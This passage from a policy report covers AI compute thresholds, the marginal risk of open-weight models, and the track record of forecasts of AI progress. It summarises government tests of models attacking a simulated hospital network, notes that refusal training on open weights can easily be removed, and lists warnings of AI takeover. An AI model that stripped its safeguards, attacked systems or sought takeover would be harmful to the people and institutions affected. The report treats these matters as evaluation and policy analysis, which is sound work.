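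Kaplan's figures, published a few days later, undercut the comparison, because most of the year's Claude models took less than ten times the proposed threshold, not a hundred times. But at the price used above, 10²⁵ operations cost $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford, and the price will probably fall. Sacks's warning about "eventually" is therefore sound unless the bill has the financial test from Anthropic's June proposal, which would spare such a start-up until it was no longer small.

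The compute used to train frontier models keeps rising, while the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability keeps falling. If legislators raise the threshold along with the frontier, the law will apply to only a few companies, but it will stop covering an ability that was alarming two years earlier. To keep covering that ability, they will have to lower the threshold repeatedly, and the law will end up applying to university departments and the small developers it was meant to spare.

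In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### What compliance costs

How much a lower threshold would hurt depends on what the duties cost. Sacks's warning is a prediction about those costs, because there is very little public evidence of them. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but neither requires developers to disclose what they spend on compliance. The RAISE Act has not yet taken effect.

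A smaller frontier developer in California has to publish seven basic facts about a model and its maker, which might take an employee a few days. It can put them in the technical description that most developers release anyway. A large developer's risk assessments could cost millions of dollars because they require specialists and computing time. But the leading companies were already doing much of this work voluntarily, so the law adds only the cost of the remaining work.

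The penalties also limit how much a company that cared only about money would spend on compliance. It would not pay $5 million to avoid a single $1 million fine, although repeated violations and bad publicity could make non-compliance more expensive. The same reasoning suggests that the EU's rules will cost the leading companies more than California's will.

When New York starts charging large developers to fund its new office, the charges will provide one firm figure for what the law costs the state. They won't include what developers spend on their own staff and tests.

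### Other ways to decide who is covered

A revenue threshold is easy to check and reliably spares start-ups, but revenue has little to do with danger. The threshold works well as an exemption from expensive paperwork, but badly when the developer is a well-funded laboratory that has not yet tried to make money, like the second one above.

A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory. It is also harder to evade than a compute threshold, since a company cannot escape it by splitting its work into many smaller training runs. But a frugal developer could build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion, especially by distillation, and officials would need access to private companies' accounts. New York's legislature originally used a narrower version, which covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes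 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Better algorithms weaken that kind of test as quickly as they weaken a compute threshold.

A test of what the model can do comes closest to measuring the danger itself. But a developer has to run the test to find out whether the law applies, so small developers pay for testing even if they turn out to be exempt. A cheap screening test would help, but once a model solves nearly all the tasks in a test, its score no longer shows how capable it is. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how models were beginning to exhaust METR's set of tasks by early 2026. In November, METR's own staff reported the same difficulty in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

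OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, avoids this problem because it does not run out of questions. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considered it a much better basis for limits than compute alone. But it would have put two of OpenAI's models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, yet it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability while o3 scored 149, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A perplexity limit set between them would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which happens after OpenAI measures perplexity. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how much of its developer's research a model does. Such a combination is harder to game but also harder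 to write into a statute.

Legislators could instead base the threshold on a company's revenue or research spending. A developer above it would have duties covering all its highly capable models, however little compute each one took. This would close the gap in SB 53 that Kaplan's figures show without affecting the 20-person start-up, and it seems the best fix for a disclosure law. Like any rule that exempts small developers, it would not cover a small laboratory that distils a dangerous model.

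For those cases a government needs some way to add an individual model, as the European Commission can. A small developer can then no longer be certain it is exempt. California has no power to add individual models. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would then have to pass them.

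## How much danger do open-weight models add?

Before a government regulates an individual model, it needs to know how dangerous that model is. Open-weight models are obvious candidates because nobody can withdraw them after release. But the harm from an irreversible release can still be small if people could do the same harm by other means. A criminal who wants to break into a computer network, for example, can already use ordinary hacking tools or a closed model. Researchers call the danger that a technology adds beyond such alternatives its marginal risk.

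### The marginal risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat: who might use the model to do what.
2. Work out how large the risk already is without open models.
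3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Present evidence of what releasing the weights would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues examined research on misuses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. They also found that people who disagreed about a misuse had often studied different steps in assessing its risk. For example, one study might show that a model explains something dangerous, and another that a textbook explains it just as well. Both findings could be right without either measuring the marginal risk.

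How much danger an open model adds also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose criminals try to break into 1,000 hospitals a year and succeed at 100 with existing tools. If they also had closed models, whose makers block most requests for help with crime, they would succeed at 110. With an open model, they would succeed at 150. The open model then adds 50 break-ins compared with existing tools, but 40 compared with closed models.

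Hospitals can also use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses. If this prevents 60 of the 150 break-ins, the total falls to 90 and the release has made hospitals safer. If it prevents only 20, the total is 130 and the release has made them less safe.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, also looked at marginal risk and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. Since then, open models have become far more capable, and government institutes have started to publish tests of how well these models can carry out cyberattacks.

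### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. One of its two kinds of test is a set of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security training, and the hardest usually need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task.

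The best open model in the comparison was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models from February, four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, was about five months behind.

The other test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

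In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Bengio and colleagues put the general gap at about a year in late 2025, while AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, puts it at four to eight months. These estimates measure different things, so AISI's two sets of hacking tests are better evidence that the gap has narrowed, at least for cyberattacks.

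The number of months by which open models trail closed ones is a poor guide to the difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. An open model six months behind may therefore have been much further behind in ability after April than before. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open models would have matched those two between August and November, but AISI warns that its results do not predict this.

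Open models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although V4-Pro did not get as far. The low price helps both a hospital that wants to test its own network and a criminal who wants to attack it.

### Kimi K3 and a hospital's network

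Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later AISI published a joint evaluation of it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The results make it possible to try the marginal risk test on a real model.

A criminal with access to part of a hospital's network, perhaps through a stolen password, might want to take over the rest. Skilled attackers can do this without AI, but it takes them many hours. A model that automates most of the work could let a skilled attacker target more hospitals or a less skilled one succeed.

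On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, according to CAISI (2026). GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. With so few runs, K3's true success rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, a criminal who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

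A real network would probably be harder to attack. Nobody was defending the simulated one, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route to the target. A criminal who fails several times on a real network may alert its owner. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

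K3 was much weaker at writing code that exploits known flaws. In tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws.

K3 seems to add some danger beyond that of older tools for hospitals with weak defences, and much less for well-defended ones. Comparing it with closed models is harder, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while criminals who use the public versions have to get past them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore understate how much K3 adds to the abilities of a criminal whom the closed models would refuse to help.

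Defenders also gain something. A hospital that cannot afford a security expert could have K3 attack a copy of its network and report the weak points. The hospital would still need staff to fix them, and small hospitals may have few to spare.

### Safeguards and biological misuse

Determined users can usually get past the safeguards on open models. AISI reports that people with access to a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, the recent open models' safeguards were weak even without modification. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that another evaluation found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading American models in ability but far behind in safety.

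Researchers are working on more durable safeguards, but AISI says no current approach guarantees safety. An official deciding whether to allow a release should therefore assume that some users will run the model without them.

There is much less public evidence about biological misuse, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its hacking tests. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Even the modified version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had not placed in its high-risk category. In biology it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. The tests tried to measure marginal risk directly, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and developers have since released much stronger open models.

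AISI also reports that the best models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at solving laboratory problems. If open models match them within a year, many more people will have this help without safeguards, although it still would not give them the materials or the practical skill.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a reason for optimism. He notes that most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median death toll of the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first small attack with AI help would frighten the government into banning everything long before anyone could cause a catastrophe.

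This argument depends on gradual progress. AISI saw large jumps in models' hacking ability in a single month, and if their biological abilities jumped the same way, the first attack might not be small. A ban would also stop open models from getting more dangerous without removing the ones people had already downloaded, so it would work only if those models could not cause the catastrophe.

### The dispute of July 2026

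Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. David Sacks saw K3's performance as an argument against regulating American companies. He wrote that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

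Other people in Washington wanted to restrict Chinese models. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced ones. Officials had considered several measures in 2025:

- adding Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would cut off American access to their models without a licence
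- issuing a security warning to discourage American companies from using the models
- making companies that host the models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches
- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains against the models.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all of these measures, but some of those officials had since left. An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months the leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models. Sacks publicly accused the closed-model laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

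According to The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026), the loudest argument began with a post by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former Trump adviser. Ball suggested that the government could, without a ban, create enough regulatory uncertainty about Chinese open models to make American companies avoid them. Sacks replied that this would corrode the rule of law. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026) reported that Ball retracted the suggestion after criticism from Yann LeCun and the investor Martin Casado.

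Sacks had a good point, because a company can read a ban and challenge it in court but can't do either with a hint. Yet Axios's sources said officials were already moving towards something similar, through purchasing rules, threats to use the Entity List, and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models. The argument also split Trump's allies and former advisers. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, called Ball a "supreme idiot" for disputing Sacks's criticisms.

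The administration then narrowed its complaint. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make K3. He called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation but covert, industrial-scale distillation unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that Kratsios's distinction would let the government act against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general.

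The public evidence for the distillation accusation was weak. OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's. Lawfare quotes Ball's view that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. China's Commerce Ministry denied the charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

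On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became its public face, though *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with organising it. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, after their absence attracted attention. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, not including Anthropic.

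The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix problems in open models. They also warned against relying on a few closed models, because one failure could affect everyone. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to target unlawful copying without broadly limiting distillation.

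Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI said that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework.

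### Amodei's reply and Techdirt's rejoinder

Amodei answered on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition, but said it would not stop criminals.

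Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether it publishes the weights makes no difference to this danger. He also worries that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and there he does think open models may be riskier. He proposed three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
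- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Mike Masnick replied in Techdirt two days later. He argued that a test would detect a dangerous ability no matter how the model had acquired it, so action on distillation "adds nothing on safety" and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also thought that mandatory testing could turn into box-checking that only the largest companies could afford.

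Masnick's first objection works against Amodei's second fear but not his first. A safety test would not stop the Chinese government from building a powerful model for its army, but making distillation harder might slow it down. American law also cannot force a company in Beijing to test a model before publishing it. Masnick's objection would be stronger if distillation contributed little to Chinese models, as Ball's comment about K3 suggests. A crackdown on distillation would then do little for security and might still burden legitimate developers.

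His objection about cost is weaker if the rules cover only the most capable models, because these cost far more to train than to test. However, developers of open-weight models have little income to pay for tests.

### What followed

The White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating whether to intervene, with options that included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After the industry protested, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive, The Decoder reported, citing the *New York Times*. Officials were still negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models separately from the government's August framework for working with developers before they release models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

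*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List for distillation. Zhou describes more limited steps, including bans on government purchases. Anthropic had also made its models harder to distil, for example by preventing users from editing the record of a conversation.

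The most important restriction concerned chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that the Commerce Department introduced a new rule in November. The restrictions cover some advanced computing that Chinese companies had been using outside China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). Z.ai's next model, expected in November, may not appear until 2027. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

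Longer intervals between open releases would widen the gap between open and closed models. Suppose each new Moonshot model is four months behind the best closed model when it comes out. Just before the next release, it would be ten months behind if Moonshot released a model every six months, and 16 months behind if it released one every 12 months. Other open developers could fill part of that gap, especially American or European ones that can still buy chips.

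The government has therefore not banned open-weight models, but has made it harder for the Chinese companies that build many of the best ones to improve them. This is close to Amodei's first proposal. His third, mandatory testing, would need a law.

### Attackers and defenders

The argument about China reflects a deeper disagreement about whether open models help defenders or attackers more. The letter's signatories think they help defenders more, as open-source software did, because many people can look for flaws and fix them. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more.

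If a closed model finds a security flaw that an open model will be able to find four to seven months later, defenders have that long to fix it. A company that installs the fix within three months is protected before the open model arrives, but a hospital that takes a year is exposed for five to eight months. Keeping the best models closed at first therefore helps organisations that act quickly, provided someone with access uses the models to look for flaws. Open models later give cheap tools to defenders who cannot get or afford the closed ones.

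Open models help defenders less in biology than in software security. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. A model that finds a software flaw can often help write the fix, but a model that designs a vaccine cannot manufacture it or vaccinate a population. His argument is persuasive if models can give attackers that much help, which nobody has shown publicly. Better defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would reduce the attackers' advantage.

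The open-source precedent supports the signatories' argument more in cybersecurity than in biology. A single answer to how much danger open models add would be wrong for at least some of them.

### When a test becomes a ban

Both sides of the July dispute accept testing in some form. They disagree about what should happen to a model that does badly, and neither Amodei's statement nor the letter sets a pass mark. Consider three possible rules for a model like K3:

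| Rule | Effect on an open model |
|---|---|
| The developer must test the model and publish the results | It can release the model, but has to pay for the tests |
| The model must lack a specified dangerous ability | It can release the model if it is weak enough |
| The model may have the ability if its safeguards reliably prevent misuse | It probably cannot release a model that has the ability |

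The last rule would favor closed developers in practice, though it sounds neutral. They could pass by monitoring their users, which open developers could not do. For models with the dangerous ability, the rule would amount to a ban on open release until researchers find better safeguards.

The rule based on ability treats open and closed models equally, but which models it restricts depends on the ability chosen. K3 might pass a rule against models that can attack well-defended companies but fail a rule against models that can attack even one small hospital.

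Just Security's proposal would require models to pass tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the American market. This would put pressure on Moonshot, which also sells access to its models. But anyone could still download a model that failed, so the rule would restrict law-abiding American companies much more than criminals. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate to prevent biological attacks because it is also at risk from them.

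The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If a harm counts as demonstrated only after someone has used a model to cause it, this standard rules out blocking a release because of test results. If a successful attack on a simulated network also counts, the signatories and Amodei disagree less than the dispute suggested.

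## How have forecasts of AI progress and harm fared?

Several groups predicted what AI would do by specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to test the charge that such forecasts are speculation. Most groups underestimated AI's abilities, though the boldest forecasters overestimated some things. Predictions of serious damage have a much weaker record, and the gravest ones are not yet due.

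### The 2022 tournament

The tournament that produced the extinction estimates discussed earlier also asked about nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", who have strong records of prediction. By the summer of 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

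| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, the superforecasters badly. If the questions had been unrelated, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the questions were closely related. Anyone who underestimated the general speed of AI progress would have got all four wrong, so the table is better read as showing one large mistake than four separate ones.

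The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse on those questions. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress rapidly.

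Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat extending the trend. A government trying to predict in 2022 what AI could do in 2025 therefore had little reason to prefer an expert's intuition to trend extrapolation.

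### How long a task AI can finish

The most influential graph of this kind comes from METR, whose staff measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. They pay skilled programmers and other specialists to do each task and record how long it takes. They then give the same tasks to an AI agent and fit a curve to its successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time.

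A simple version of the curve gives the chance of success as

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a ten-hour task and a 20% chance on one of 160 hours. A long horizon at 50% can therefore go with a much shorter one at a level of reliability that an employer would accept.

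The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. Most of the tasks involve software and have instructions clear enough for a computer to mark the result. The people who set the times were new to the tasks, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire two hours, and perhaps takes someone who knows the project much less.

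METR originally estimated that time horizons, the length of tasks AI models can complete, doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that after a revision in early 2026, the trend looked closer to tenfold a year. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports their finding that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

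An independent check suggests that METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. The check could not rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

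Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the earlier growth in time horizons less impressive than it looked and the later growth more impressive.

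A more damaging criticism is that the tasks leave out parts of real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use in their own research. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes.

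Some of this gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from another index, and discusses the objections that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies. But even if the true ratio is a quarter of Naam's, a forecast that converts benchmark hours directly into hours of research work would be badly wrong.

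### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters knew about the faster trend by 2026, but their forecasts were still often too low. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that Cotra added a little in case progress had sped up. By early March the forecast already looked too low.

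Cotra also made ten predictions about particular tasks, giving five a probability of about 80% and five about 20%. If those probabilities were right, AI would manage four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports the results as of mid-August. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the year's mathematics olympiad, and could probably make a passable simple game. It had also roughly met one of the harder predictions by proving new mathematics good enough for a leading journal, though people doubted that it could write the paper well.

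Other tasks were further off. Cotra could not find a good example of an AI agent organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and thought agents clearly could not organise a wedding. Overall, AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had expected, but the ones it reached early were mostly on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so most of the predicted increase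 had occurred in under three weeks.

The panel's longer forecasts are harder to judge. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, meaning that it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Naam's reconstruction from benchmark scores would put the best model's horizon at almost 27 hours by September 2026, years ahead of both forecasts, but Naam gives that figure as an example of a misleading number.

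The experts also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI could outperform the great majority of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work. If that happens, their median forecast for the year is 2050. They answered before the summer's advances, so their view may have changed.

Two other records are mixed. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. This hit rate means little unless we know how difficult the predictions were. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* examines Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay, which predicted that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In June 2026, the grader left that prediction open and judged that the essay was wrong to expect open models to fade.

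### AI 2027

Critics of AI forecasting often have *AI 2027* in mind. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but each had a later median, the date by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened. Much of the public discussion missed this distinction.

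In February 2026 the team compared the scenario with what had happened in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) includes these results:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue, at a yearly rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| When the leading company would be worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
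| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they judged that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. The scenario placed the automation of AI research in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, the same events would come about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 more likely because they expected the growth of computing power to slow.

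The score depends on how the predictions are graded. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, but the team thought this gave too much weight to computing power. The scenario's graph of coding horizons also contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace predicted by the line in the graph, but slightly ahead of the corrected line. The team published its calculations, but forecasters who grade themselves have to make many choices like these.

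*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by August the team put AI progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. The scenario's early 2026 chapter, about AI taking over coding, had held up well. The next chapter had not, because China had not merged its AI companies into one national effort and the poll the team was using showed no rise in public attention to AI.

As discussed earlier, METR then estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. All of these forecasters now expect that in 2027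 a company could replace its human researchers with AI and be better off.

A team that critics accuse of exaggeration had therefore been too cautious by its own reckoning. But this rests on one heavily redacted report on one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. At the bottom of that range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2, and the scenario would no longer have underestimated progress on this measure.

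The team's expected dates moved later during 2025, slightly earlier in August 2026 and much earlier in November. It is reasonable to change a forecast when evidence arrives, but a forecast that can move by a year or more in three months gives only a rough idea of the deadline to a legislator who needs two years to pass and enforce a law.

### Predictions of serious harm

Predictions of harm that give a date are rarer, and many describe what AI might make possible rather than what will happen. The table compares some prominent warnings with the outcomes so far.

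| Warning | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019: people could use its GPT-2 model to mass-produce fake news and spam | No date | OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 |
| World Economic Forum, January 2024: false information, made worse by AI, is the most severe global risk for two years | January 2026 | Little measured effect on the elections of 2024 |
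| Amodei, July 2023: AI could enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks in two to three years | July 2025 to July 2026 | Companies could not rule out that models help novices; no publicly known attack |
| Amodei, September 2026: a group of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet in 6 to 12 months | March to September 2027 | Not yet due |
| Christiano, November 2026: the chance of an AI takeover within a year is closer to 10% than to 1% | November 2027 | Not yet due |

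OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was an early test of the idea that fluent AI text would flood the world with propaganda. The company at first withheld the largest version. Outside researchers found that readers considered its output fairly credible and that extremists could adapt the model, so OpenAI was right about what the model could do. But in May 2024, OpenAI described five covert influence campaigns that had used its much better models, and none had gained much of an audience. Getting people to see and believe propaganda had always been harder than writing it.

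The warnings about elections fared similarly in 2024. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, and the figure excludes anything the fact-checkers didn't examine.

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) cites a count that puts such spending in the 2026 American midterms at more than 3,000 times its 2024 level. Some of the advertisements merely replaced stock footage, but one showed a Texas Senate candidate giving a speech that never took place. The spending figures don't show whether the advertisements changed any votes. They do make it risky to conclude from 2024 that the warnings about elections were simply wrong, because some of them may have been early.

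Amodei told senators that AI might soon fill in the missing steps for someone planning a biological attack. This prediction about AI's ability has held up better than many people expected. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project considered its own similar prediction on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to stricter safeguards. But nobody has publicly linked AI to an attack that killed large numbers of people. This could mean that the models still don't help enough, that the safeguards work, or that very few people are trying.

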